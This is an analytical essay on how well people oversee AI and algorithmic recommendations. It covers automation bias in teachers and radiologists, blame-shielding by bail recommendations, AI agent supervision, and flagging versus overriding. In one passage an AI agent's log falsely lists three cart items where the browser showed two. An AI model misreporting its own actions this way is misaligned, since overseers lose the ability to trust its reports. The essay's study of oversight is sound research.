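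*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) reports a large experiment at a spare-parts chain where merchants could adjust the sales forecasts that went into an inventory algorithm. This raised profitability by an average of 4.92% compared with automation alone. The merchants could add what they knew about demand, while the algorithm still worked out the stock. Letting people adjust a tool's inputs may be safer than letting them replace its final decision, but the two experiments did not compare the two directly, and the difference in results could come from the products or the tools.

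Kesavan and colleagues also found that more accurate forecasts do not necessarily bring higher profits. A company that judged its merchants only by the accuracy of their adjustments could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about whether to let them intervene.

These experiments show how letting people intervene affects profits, but not whether merchants studied the products more closely because they had this power, or whether they would have done as well by warning someone else.

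### Errors that reviewers leave in place

The opposite failure, missing an error, is easier to study because experimenters can plant wrong outputs. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) planted them in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, a study of 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's five answers and a list showing which were right. Teachers were told that the work had been given 5 out of 10, and they could change this to any other grade.

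The grade of 5 was always wrong. For some teachers, four of the five answers were right, so the fair grade was 8 and the 5 was too harsh. For others, only one answer was right, so the fair grade was 2 and the 5 was too lenient. The researchers also told teachers, at random, that the 5 came from either a colleague or an AI, then measured how far each teacher's grade was from the fair one.

| Error in the original grade | Average distance from the fair grade, human label | Average distance from the fair grade, AI label |
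|---|---|---|
| Three points too harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Three points too lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 |

Teachers corrected harsh grades less when they thought an AI, rather than a person, had given them. Goulas and colleagues estimate that the corrections were 0.30 points, or 22%, smaller after adjusting for differences between the teachers. The raw averages in the table differ by only 0.20 points, or about 14%. For lenient grades, there was no statistically significant difference between corrections to grades labeled as AI and those labeled as human.

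The table also points to a larger problem, which is that teachers' final grades were still 1.4 to 1.9 points from the fair grade on average, whoever had supposedly given the original 5. Leaving the 5 in place would have put them three points away, and the list made the fair grade easy to work out. Some teachers may have disagreed that the grade should depend only on the number of right answers, as several commented that they also consider illness, learning difficulties and family circumstances.

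Goulas and colleagues think teachers accepted harsh AI grades because strictness made the AI seem competent. The evidence for this is mixed. Teachers who thought the grader was more competent tended to correct less of its error, but they rated its competence only after choosing a grade. On average, teachers also rated the human grader as more competent than the AI, even when the grade was harsh.

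The effect of the AI label on harsh grades was clear among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou calls this "counterintuitive and concerning". But some groups' ranges of uncertainty overlap, so it is too early to conclude that teachers who are confident with technology make worse reviewers. The teachers also had little reason to work hard, since no real student's grade was at stake.

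### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

Specialists can fail to correct an AI's errors even in their own field. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a category from BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. Its suggestions were correct for the first 10 mammograms, which served as training, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

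The radiologists did much worse when the suggestion was wrong. Very experienced readers chose the correct category 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% of the time when it was wrong. The table's last column applies the reported rates to the 28 correct and 12 wrong suggestions in the main set.

| Reader | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Expected number correct out of 40 |
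|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 24.7 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 25.7 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 28.5 |
| Nobody (accept every suggestion) | 100% | 0% | 28 |

By this calculation, the very experienced radiologists corrected between five and six wrong suggestions and changed about five correct ones to wrong ones. Their review hardly changed the number of correct answers, and the less experienced readers lowered it. Readers erred both by accepting wrong suggestions and by rejecting correct ones, although the paper's title mentions only the first error, automation bias. The count treats every wrong category as equally serious, but a reader who is off by one step on the scale might still send the patient for the right test.

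The size of the drop may not carry over to ordinary practice. Suggestions that are right ten times in a row and then wrong 30% of the time could mislead even a careful reader. Dratsch and colleagues also compared mammograms that had correct suggestions with mammograms that had wrong ones, rather than the same images with and without help, so some of the drop could come from differences in how hard the images were to read.

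Experience protected readers more from the AI's mistakes in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers checked each of 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery), both with and without the AI's marks. On scans where the AI had marked something harmless as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings with the marks and 19 of 30 without them. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings either way. Only a few readers had each level of experience, so these numbers could reflect individual habits.

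Reviewers who sometimes follow an AI's wrong suggestions can still do better with it than without it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes the MASAI trial, which randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women in Sweden's breast screening programme to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. Readers with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading. They were equally good at clearing women who did not have cancer, and the reading workload fell by 44%. The trial measured the combined performance of the radiologists and the AI, so it doesn't show how often a radiologist's override helped.

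### Explanations that discourage useful overrides

If reviewers leave errors in place because they can't tell why the AI made a recommendation, an explanation should help. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 228 evaluators who screened 48 early-stage innovations. Some worked without AI, some saw an AI's recommendation to accept or reject each one, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

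Across 3,002 decisions, people with AI help were 19% more likely to agree with its recommendations, especially when the AI rejected an idea. Written rationales increased this agreement, and more persuasive ones increased it more, but they did not improve the quality of decisions beyond what the recommendation alone did.

*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes a later version of the research that is less favourable to explanations. In the 2025 version, evaluators did better with either kind of AI help than without it. In the later version, recommendations improved decisions only when they came without rationales. The rationales led evaluators to reject more ideas that an independent expert panel thought should go forward. The researchers describe the loss as a fall in "productive overrides", cases in which a person spots and rejects a flawed recommendation.

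They attribute this to evaluators reading the persuasive text instead of checking the idea for themselves. This fits the economic models, in which people do less of their own research when they expect the AI to be right, except that a rationale can have this effect without making the AI more accurate. The study uses the expert panel's opinion as a stand-in for the truth, so an idea that the panel liked might still have failed.

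All the evaluators made their own decisions. An explanation might be more useful to a reviewer who can only flag an error, because it gives her a specific claim to dispute when she has to convince someone else.

### Checking the work of AI agents

AI agents, which carry out a series of actions such as browsing websites and filling in forms, give a reviewer more to check than a single recommendation does. The final answer may look right even if the agent misread a page several steps earlier. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 participants, of how people look for such errors. The studies used Magentic-UI, which operates a web browser and shows the user a record of its steps. Users can edit the agent's plan or take over the browser, and the agent must ask for approval before it does anything irreversible.

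In the first study, employees of a large technology company supervised three tasks at once. They could step in, but many of the results were still wrong. Among attempts that did not run out of time or hit technical problems, users and the agent together failed at one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe collections, and ten of twelve calculations of the savings from annual aquarium passes. In the failed pizza order, the participant read and believed the agent's log, which listed three items added to the cart, although the browser showed only two.

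Part of the difficulty was that participants found the record long and repetitive. Eight of the twelve wanted to do something else while the agent worked and check the result later. One participant said that after missing the moment, "it's hard for me to go back".

Shorter summaries also caused problems. In the second study, participants used one of three new displays to judge whether an agent's finished answer was correct. They found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process. People who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent had approached the task reasonably, and the flowchart encouraged this reasoning by showing the plan without the details of how the agent had carried it out. The most successful display listed the task's requirements and whether the answer met each one.

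Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built an interface around the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In the third study, participants found errors faster with it, by about 0.65 standard deviations. Their accuracy improved by only 0.18 standard deviations, which the researchers do not consider meaningful, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. With 12 participants, the study could easily have failed to detect a moderate improvement in accuracy. A company that measured only its reviewers' time and confidence would have considered the new interface a clear success.

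Another way to give people authority over an agent is to make it wait for their permission before it acts. Like an override rate, the share of requests that users approve is by itself a poor measure of how well they check. If 20 of an agent's 1,000 requests are harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 98%, but so does someone who refuses 20 at random. A company could tell the two apart only if it knew which requests were harmful.

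Permission requests also cover only the steps that the designers thought risky. In Magentic-UI, a payment for the wrong tickets would trigger a request, but a wrong answer about the price of aquarium passes would not, because the agent only reports a number and the family might buy the passes themselves a week later.

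## How a machine recommendation shields those who follow it

A reviewer can spot an AI's error and still let it stand. Suppose an algorithm recommends detaining a defendant and the bail judge thinks it is wrong. If she releases him and he attacks someone, people will ask why she ignored the warning. If the algorithm had recommended release, she could point out that she had followed it. She has full power to override it either way, but people will blame her less for a mistake if she followed the recommendation. This can happen without automation bias, since she may have studied the case carefully and trusted the algorithm no more than it deserves.

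### Predictions and recommendations

A prediction estimates what will happen, such as a 15% chance that a defendant will miss court, while a recommendation names an action, such as releasing him. To turn a prediction into a recommendation, someone has to choose a cut-off, and the right cut-off depends on how bad each kind of mistake is.

Kentucky's bail system shows how much this choice matters. From March 2011 to June 2013, officials scored each defendant from 0 to 24 by adding points for 12 yes-or-no questions. For example, a new charge while another case was pending added seven points, and a prior felony conviction added one. They told the judge only whether the risk was low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more).

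In June 2011 a new state law recommended that judges release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, the sum a defendant must post to leave jail. The recommendation covered 90% of cases, but judges had previously released defendants without money bail in only about a third. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, calculates that a recommendation matching the judges' existing practice would have applied only to risk scores below 4. Legislators could have chosen either cut-off without changing anyone's score.

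### How blame changes the decision

A recommendation can give a reviewer information about the risk, and it can also change what she stands to lose. In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) separate these two effects in a model.

Suppose a judge considers the recommendation along with her own information and puts the chance that the defendant will miss court or commit a crime at p. Let F be the cost of detaining someone who would have behaved, and W the cost of releasing someone who doesn't. Releasing the defendant has an expected cost of pW and detaining him has an expected cost of (1 − p)F. If blame plays no part, she releases him when:

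p ≤ F / (F + W)

Now suppose she bears an extra cost, s, if she releases him against a recommendation to detain and he misbehaves. She bears a different extra cost, t, if she detains him against a recommendation to release and he would have behaved. Her rule then depends on the recommendation:

Recommendation to detain: release if p ≤ F / (F + W + s)

Recommendation to release: release if p ≤ (F + t) / (F + t + W)

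For example, let F = 1, W = 4, s = 4 and t = 1. Without blame, she releases anyone whose risk is 20% or less. With blame, this limit falls to about 11% when the algorithm recommends detention and rises to about 33% when it recommends release. If she puts a defendant's risk at 15%, she detains him when the algorithm recommends it, although she would release him without blame. Blame makes her require more evidence of an error before she overrides the algorithm, but it doesn't change how well she recognises errors.

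McLaughlin and Spiess expect s to be larger than t in many settings. When a judge jails a harmless defendant, nobody sees that the defendant would have behaved if released. A doctor who orders an unnecessary test may annoy an insurer but is unlikely to face a malpractice suit. Recommendations to choose the cautious option should therefore be the hardest to override.

McLaughlin and Spiess prove that this kind of blame makes reviewers follow recommendations at least as often as before, and that it can only worsen decisions on average, because reviewers act less on what they alone know. The damage can be small. In one of their examples, the judge and the algorithm each see a random number between 0 and 1, and the defendant misbehaves if the two numbers add up to 1 or more. The algorithm recommends detention when its number is above a half. With F = 1 and W = 4, the average loss from mistakes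 is 0.40 per defendant when the judge works alone. The recommendation reduces this to 0.20, and adding a blame penalty of s = 4 raises it only to about 0.205. A judge who never released anyone against a recommendation would average 0.225, still much better than a judge without the algorithm. In other settings the harm is greater, and a recommendation can leave decisions worse than if there were none.

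The proof also assumes that the reviewer weighs evidence correctly. Most bail judges in the mid-Atlantic study made decisions worse by overriding the algorithm, so blame that discouraged them from overriding it might have improved the results.

McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that designers give the more distorting recommendation less often, or let the algorithm output "don't know" when its prediction is uncertain. The reviewer then has no recommendation to defy or to use as an excuse. Showing a score without a recommendation may not solve the problem, because a doctor might treat a high score as advice to order a test. Designers could withhold mid-range scores, which give the least guidance, but reviewers would then lose some useful information.

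### Testing the effect in Kentucky

Courts often introduce scores and recommendations together, which makes their effects hard to separate. In Kentucky, judges already had access to the risk levels when a new law added recommendations. A pretrial officer phoned a judge within 24 hours of a defendant's arrival at the jail and described the defendant and the alleged offence, and the judge set bail within a few minutes. Under the new law, judges still made the decision and could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

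If recommendations only tell judges about risk, the law should have had little effect on their decisions. If following a recommendation also reduces blame, judges should have become more lenient towards low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. Albright models the reduced blame as a fall in W, the harm to the judge from a release that goes wrong, rather than as a penalty for harshness. In the example above, halving W from 4 to 2 raises the risk limit for release from 20% to 33%, the same change that the penalty t produced.

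Albright studied more than 130,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. The same law also required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for some minor offences, so Albright left those offences out to keep the mix of defendants comparable.

The first design, called difference-in-differences, compares how decisions changed for two groups. Low-risk and moderate-risk defendants got the new recommendation, while high-risk defendants did not. Relative to the high-risk group, the share of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points from 31%, or about 50%. The rise appeared at every score from 0 to 13. This method assumes that the two groups would have followed the same trend without the law. Their trends matched before the law, but the data cover less than three months of that period because Kentucky had changed its scoring system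 in March.

The second design, a difference-in-discontinuities, compares defendants who scored 13 with those who scored 14. The two groups had almost the same predicted risk, but only those who scored 13 got the recommendation. After the law, they were 12.7 percentage points more likely to receive a lenient decision. Some of this gap had other causes, since judges heard "moderate" rather than "high" for these defendants, and fewer of them had prior felony convictions. But those differences also existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 points. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves 6.2 points for the recommendation. Judges were lenient to 16% of defendants with a score of 14, so 6.2 points is an increase of about 40%.

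### Correcting for judges who hadn't used the scores

The law also required judges to consider the risk levels, which had previously been optional. Some of the apparent effect could therefore come from judges who started using the levels in 2011.

To estimate how often judges used the labels before the law, Albright looked at the cutoff between scores of 5 and 6, where the label changes from low to moderate but the recommendation stays the same. The low label made a lenient decision more likely by 7.9 percentage points before the law and 9.9 points after it. If judges who started using the labels responded to them like those who already did, judges had been using them in about 80% of cases before the law (7.9 divided by 9.9).

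Let L be the effect, in percentage points, of hearing "moderate" instead of "high" at the upper line. The 6.2-point estimate includes this effect for the 20% of cases in which judges hadn't used the labels before, so:

Effect of the recommendation = 6.2 − 0.2 × L

The old gap of 6.5 points was 80% of L plus any effect of prior convictions, so L could be at most about 8.1 points. This puts the recommendation's own effect between 4.6 and 6.2 points, an increase of 30–40% in lenient decisions for defendants near the line.

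This range is calculated as if the 80% figure were exact, although it comes from noisy data. If judges had used the labels in only half of cases, the same calculation would give a lower bound of about zero.

A separate check makes an effect that small less likely. Albright looked at people arrested for misdemeanours who had a score of 0, which meant they had no prior convictions, missed court dates or pending cases. A judge hardly needed a label to see that these defendants were low-risk, yet the share who got lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

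### Is blame the reason?

Albright's results are good evidence that a recommendation can change decisions without giving judges new information about risk. In McKay's *Who decides?* (2025), Albright suggests this happens because "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature". The results don't show this, because court records don't measure blame.

Other explanations fit the same data. Judges may have thought the legislature was entitled to set bail policy, or preferred not to give a reason for overriding. McLaughlin and Spiess also show that their model can describe a reviewer who feels a loss more strongly after departing from a recommendation, so a judge might be avoiding regret rather than public anger.

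Later evidence from Kentucky fits poorly with the blame explanation. The American Judges Association's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2017) summarises research by Megan Stevenson on more than a million cases there. She found that the law significantly changed how judges set bail, but the changes faded as judges returned to their old habits. A judge could presumably still have blamed the law for a lenient decision years later, so the decline looks more like a new instruction losing its effect. Judges may also have found that the law protected them less than they had hoped.

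Any protection the recommendation offered was too weak to persuade most judges to follow it routinely. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculate that full compliance would have raised the pretrial release rate for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants by 37 percentage points. It rose by four, from 63% to 67%, and within a couple of years it was lower than before the law. This rate includes people who paid bail, which helps explain why it changed less than the share released without money bail. The median judge overruled the lenient recommendation about two-thirds of the time. Kentucky elects its judges, and Stevenson and Doleac argue that voters may punish a judge for releasing someone who commits a crime but not notice when she jails someone harmless.

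Albright found that judges also departed from the recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Stevenson told The Intercept (2020) that judges interpreted "moderate risk" as low risk for white defendants and as a sign of higher risk for Black defendants.

The most direct evidence about blame comes from judges. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges in four large American criminal courts. Several feared news coverage of a release that went wrong, and judges in one county described a local newspaper "rule" of avoiding decisions that might put them in the next day's paper. One judge said that when a victim wanted a defendant detained, he sometimes cited the risk score to justify a bond instead. Esthappan found that judges risked political consequences for releasing someone against a score, but not for being harsher than the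 score suggested.

In the hearings Esthappan observed, most judges began by announcing that a "statistically validated risk assessment" guided their decisions. When a score was politically inconvenient, they often said they were ruling "despite" it. This is good evidence that judges use scores to deflect criticism, but weaker evidence that scores change their decisions, since a judge might decide first and mention the score only if it helps her case.

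Albright also gives examples of people who faced or feared blame for departing from a recommendation. After a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime, Milwaukee's district attorney faced calls for removal, partly because the bail was inconsistent with the man's risk assessment. A school therapist described how hard it is to ignore an algorithm that rates someone as high-risk: "you're just going to let them go?" These anecdotes don't establish how much extra blame people typically face. Researchers can measure that more directly by asking mock jurors to judge doctors who followed or rejected an AI's advice.

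### Judges facing re-election

If judges want to avoid blame, they should be more likely to follow a recommendation to detain when they face re-election. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang tested this in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), using 38,953 cases from November 2016 to July 2019. Of the 55 bail judges in the study, 17 faced re-election in 2017.

Just before the election, the judges on the ballot became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. The researchers found little change in pretrial misconduct and concluded that this kind of public scrutiny doesn't make judges use the algorithm more effectively.

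The timing suggests that public scrutiny affected the judges, but they may not have feared blame for contradicting the algorithm. An election makes any release that goes wrong more damaging to a judge, which raises W in the model and makes her more cautious even if she ignores the recommendation. The extra caution might be most visible among high-risk defendants, whom the algorithm also recommends detaining. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare defendants with nearly the same risk but different recommendations, as Albright did in Kentucky.

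These judges also can't have made most of their decisions out of fear of blame. Angelova and colleagues report that, over the whole period, judges released 67% of the defendants the algorithm recommended detaining and detained only 12% of those it recommended releasing. About 13 of every 100 cases were therefore releases against the recommendation, the politically riskier kind of override, and about 10 were detentions against it.

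### Immigration officers

Officers at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) don't face elections, but their supervisors can overrule them. ICE uses a risk-assessment tool that could originally recommend detaining a person, releasing them or referring the case to a supervisor. In 2017 the agency changed the tool so that it never recommended release. *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) found that release decisions then fell from around 10% to around 5% of all decisions.

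Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who decided to release someone against the tool's recommendation. An officer who thought a person should go free was therefore less likely to secure their release, and had a new reason to worry about defending the decision.

The fall in releases is large, but Albright points out that the tool's risk predictions changed at the same time as its recommendations, so how much each contributed is unknown. Officers may also have read the new version as an order from the agency. Evans and Koulish (2020) obtained the tool's algorithm and concluded in *Manipulating Risk* that political preferences drove its recommendations, which followed enforcement policy rather than risk.

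### What a low override rate can mean

A low override rate might mean that the AI is usually right or that reviewers aren't checking its work. Given the Kentucky results, it might also mean that reviewers disagree with the AI but follow it anyway.

Suppose an algorithm recommends detaining 100 defendants, and the judge estimates the risk at below 11% for 30 of them, between 11% and 20% for 20, and above 20% for 50. With the figures from the earlier example, she would release 50 if blame played no part, but only 30 if she expected blame for contradicting the algorithm. Her override rate would fall from 50% to 30%, even though she would still think the algorithm was wrong about the other 20. A court administrator might mistake this fall for growing trust in the algorithm. Training her to recognise the algorithm's errors wouldn't help those 20 defendants, because she already thinks that detaining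 them is a mistake.

Some judges seem to follow scores they don't agree with. Esthappan cites a national survey in which 63% of judges said they always or often agreed with risk scores, while 79% said they always or often made decisions consistent with the recommendations. So at least 16% of the judges must have usually followed the recommendations without usually agreeing with the scores. A court could look for such cases by asking judges to record their own decision before they see the recommendation, or to report confidentially when they followed one they thought was wrong.

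Counting overrides separately for each kind of recommendation also helps. The judges in the election study overrode 23% of recommendations overall, but that figure doesn't show how much more often they overrode recommendations to detain than recommendations to release. Even separate rates can fail to show a change in the recommendations themselves. After ICE removed the option to recommend release, officers followed recommendations to detain at only a slightly lower rate than before, but the share of decisions ending in release fell by half.

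## Reviewers who can only flag or report

A judge who thinks a recommendation is wrong can act on her own opinion, even if she fears the blame, but a reviewer who can only flag an AI's output has to persuade someone else. Because a mistaken flag does less harm than a mistaken override, the reviewer may flag outputs that she wouldn't override if she could. But she may also check outputs less carefully, because someone else will decide.

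### When a flag is worth raising

Suppose that missing an error and spoiling a correct output do equal harm. A reviewer who can override should do so when she thinks the output is more likely to be wrong than right, which means a chance of error above 50%. Now suppose she can only flag, and a senior colleague acts on 90% of her correct flags and 20% of her mistaken ones. If p is the chance that the output is wrong, a flag does more good than harm when:

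0.9p > 0.2(1 − p)

This is true when p is above about 18%, so she should flag many outputs that she shouldn't override. If reading each flag also takes her colleague time worth a tenth of an error, the threshold rises to about 27%.

The colleague's judgment also improves the result for the AI that gets 50 of 1,000 outputs wrong. The invented reviewer catches 30 of the wrong outputs and objects to 95 correct ones. When she could override the AI, she left 115 errors. If she can only flag the same 125 outputs, her colleague acts on 27 of the 30 correct flags and 19 of the 95 mistaken ones. That leaves 50 − 27 + 19 = 42 errors, eight fewer than the AI makes alone.

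| What the colleague does with the 125 flags | Wrong outputs corrected | Correct outputs spoiled | Errors at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks each one (acts on 90% of correct and 20% of mistaken flags) | 27 | 19 | 42 |
| Ignores them all | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Acts on a fifth of them at random | 6 | 19 | 63 |
| Approves them all | 30 | 95 | 115 |

The review achieves nothing if the colleague who receives the flags ignores them all, and the 115 errors return if he approves them all unread. Acting on 90% of the correct flags still leaves things worse than no review if he also acts on more than about 28% of the mistaken ones.

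The reviewer's own threshold matters too. Given her ability to tell correct outputs from wrong ones (a d′ of 1.53), at the best threshold for overriding she would replace about 10 outputs and leave 47 errors, while at the best threshold for flagging she would flag about 63 and leave 39. If she flagged too readily, marking 84% of the wrong outputs and 30% of the correct ones, her colleague would have 327 flags to read, and 69 errors would remain even if he read the last flag as carefully as the first.

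Whether a colleague checks a flag may depend on what it contains. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which is about software that writes code, argues that a flag without supporting evidence "is only a notification" and can sit unread. Someone who receives only a risk score must either repeat the search or trust the score without checking. The same is true of a radiographer's note that says only "possible error". If the radiographer circles the worrying spot, the senior doctor can check it in seconds.

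A badly handled flag can also close a case too early. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates checks on American food benefits in which an AI flags cases and people correct them. In one version, only cases without flags could still go to ordinary review, so an error that the AI missed could be corrected later, but a flagged error that a person failed to fix could not. The difference was small, with 25 jurisdictions meeting the target when the AI detected fewer errors and 24 when people corrected fewer of the flagged ones.

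### Reporting a feature and judging a violation

In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested whether people report the facts behind a violation more readily than they declare a violation. They wrote four simple rules about office or school clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and comments in an online forum. They collected 2,000 pictures or texts for each rule. The forum rule banned comments that were negative about characteristics such as race or religion, threatened someone or used obscene language.

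Some participants reported which of these three features a comment had, without seeing the rule. The researchers counted the comment as a violation if a participant reported any of them. Other participants read the rule, decided whether the comment broke it, and then chose the features that justified their answer. Twenty people from each group assessed each item, and 3,373 people took part in the whole study.

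Under all four rules, the answers of people who only reported features made items count as violations more often. On average, the share of people whose answers made an item a violation was higher in that group by less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and by 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs. The difference was least consistent for comments, the task closest to content moderation. The two groups differed significantly on 3.5% of individual comments, compared with 37.8% of meals, although with 20 answers per group, only a large gap on an item could reach significance.

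Some of the gap could come from how the researchers counted violations, because someone reporting features had three chances to create one, and a single careless answer was enough. But for 11 of the 12 features, people judging violations were also less likely to report the feature itself, so the counting can't explain everything. A lack of context can't either, because a third group reported features knowing what they were for, such as deciding whether a comment was respectful, and their answers still differed from those of people judging violations.

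Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people judging a violation worry more about wrongly accusing someone, which in signal detection terms would mean they have a higher threshold. The experiment can't confirm this, because calculating a catch rate or a false alarm rate requires right answers, and questions such as how short a skirt must be to count as short have no agreed answer.

The experiment also doesn't directly test authority, because it varied the question participants were asked, not their legal power. Nobody in either group could remove a comment, and nobody was checking an AI's work. A radiographer who flags a reading knows he is accusing the software, and perhaps a colleague, of a mistake. His flag is closer to a verdict than to a neutral description of the image, so losing the final say might lower his threshold for flagging by less than these gaps suggest. The researchers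 also recruited the groups in consecutive batches of online jobs instead of assigning people at random, although the difference remained after they adjusted for demographics.

The results give a reason not to treat flags as decisions. A platform that automatically removed every comment with a reported feature would probably remove more comments than if it asked the same people to apply the rule.

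### Sharing the work with another checker

Social loafing is the tendency to put less effort into a task when sharing it than when doing it alone. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, tested for it by having 42 students search 320 pictures of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. About half believed a robot arm had inspected the boards first, and they saw red marks where it had supposedly found defects. The others worked alone and saw no marks.

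Each picture was blurry except for a small square that the student moved with the mouse, which let the researchers measure how much of the board each student searched and for how long. The robot marked all 72 defects in the first three-quarters of the session and 19 of 24 in the last quarter. On average, students who worked with the robot found 3.3 of the five unmarked defects, and students who worked alone found 4.2.

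Yet both groups uncovered around 90% of each board, spent about the same time on it, and said they had worked hard. Cymek and colleagues think students with the robot looked at the defects without paying full attention. If so, a hospital that judged its reviewers by time per scan could miss this inattention.

Something other than loafing could also explain the result. Students who worked alone had practised finding unmarked defects throughout the session, and they had 24 to find in the last quarter, while the others had five. People tend to miss more targets when targets are rare. The statistical evidence is also weak, because the reported p-value of 0.029 seems to come from a one-sided test, and the result would narrowly miss the usual 5% standard in a two-sided test.

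Earlier experiments had mixed results. Cymek and colleagues describe one in which two people checked the quality of chemical products in turn. When the first person made almost no mistakes, the second checked less often over time and missed more defects than people who worked alone. Cymek and colleagues also cite *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), in which people monitored an automated process alone or with a partner, as evidence that loafing occurs even in teams of two. But people who worked with a robot or another person to fill gift bags performed no differently than when they worked alone.

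The partner's quality may explain some of this variation. According to *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, past research did not find loafing with a moderately reliable partner, and a poor partner can make people work harder. A reviewer might therefore relax most when the AI is very good, or when she thinks the colleague who reads her flags will catch her mistakes.

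Suppose the invented reviewer's catch rate fell in the same proportion as the students' did, from 60% to about 47%, while her false alarms stayed the same. Having her colleague check each flag would then leave 48 errors instead of 42, so the arrangement would lose about three-quarters of its benefit.

However, these experiments are about having another checker, not losing the final say. In the circuit-board task, the students checked last, and nobody could reject their marks. A reviewer who flags outputs usually checks before the person who decides. That person sees the flags but often not the outputs the reviewer let through, so may never learn what the reviewer missed. The Zurich card game gives more direct evidence about losing the right to decide, although its players weren't looking for mistakes.

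### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people either to make the final decision on a set of AI outputs or only to flag errors in them, although there may be one in the medical or psychological literature. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021) surveys the design of more than 100 studies under the headings of the decision task, the AI and the help it gives, and the measures of success, but it has no heading for the reviewer's authority.

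Such an experiment would have to measure both the catch rate and the false alarm rate. If people who can only flag simply need less evidence, both rates should be higher than for people with the final say. If they pay less attention, d′ should fall. If both happen, the effects could cancel out in the catch rate, leaving only a rise in false alarms. The experimenter would also need to vary how often the decision-maker accepts flags, because the reviewer's incentive to look depends on it.

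### Trusted flaggers

Social media moderation is an example of flagging outside the laboratory. Platforms use automated filters to find prohibited posts, and outside organisations report some of the posts the filters miss. Under the Digital Services Act, the European Union's main law on online platforms, national regulators award some of these organisations the status of "trusted flagger" for their expertise in identifying particular kinds of illegal content.

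Radel-Cormann (2026) explains in *Publication of a study on trusted flaggers and Commission's draft guidelines* that platforms must give priority to notices from trusted flaggers and decide on them without undue delay. The news agency Agence Europe counts more than 70 trusted flaggers and reports that platforms must still verify that the flagged content is illegal. A trusted flagger can therefore get a post reviewed sooner but can't remove it.

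Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin (2026) interviewed representatives of seven trusted flaggers for *There is literally zero funding*. Some had trouble getting platforms to accept their notices. One said that Meta took only 20 links at a time, so it had to split up long reports. Another said that one platform gave it an hour to submit up to ten links, after which it had to ask for access again. A third said that platforms asked for the same information twice and then "ghosted" it. One organisation went to its regulator after a platform repeatedly declined its notices.

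By contrast, the representative of an organisation that reported intellectual property infringements described "a very high success rate" and thought this was because such cases are more black and white than political ones. This fits the argument about evidence, since a platform can check a counterfeit logo more easily than a claim that a political post breaks the law.

Regulators can suspend or revoke an organisation's trusted flagger status if it sends inaccurate notices. This gives trusted flaggers a reason to keep their threshold for flagging high, even though they don't make the final decision. One of the seven trusted flaggers has two people evaluate all content.

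The work also takes a lot of effort for an uncertain return. The interviewees' organisations received no extra funding for it, and in some of them staff fitted it around other duties. One interviewee said the reporting process seemed "designed to make your work miserable". They still kept reporting, perhaps because they cared about the cause, and few salaried reviewers of AI outputs will care as much about their work. The seven organisations volunteered for the study, and Sekwenz and colleagues did not interview the platforms, which might have complained about poor notices.

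It is hard to work out from public records what share of notices platforms act on. Under the Digital Services Act, trusted flaggers must publish annual reports, which the European Commission says must cover their notices and the platforms' responses. But one interviewee saw fewer than ten of their organisation's notices in the EU's database of moderation decisions, although the organisation had submitted tens of them. HateAid (2025), a group that campaigns against online abuse, reports that YouTube consistently removed only about a third of reported content, and that removal rates for illegal content on Facebook and Instagram fell significantly in early 2025. Those figures don't show how often the platforms were wrong, because some of the reported posts may have been legal.

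### Dispute bodies and their reversal rates

The Digital Services Act also lets users take a platform's decision to an independent dispute body. The platform must engage with the process in good faith, but the body's decisions are not binding. The platform can refuse to change anything, so the body has no more formal authority than a reviewer who can only flag.

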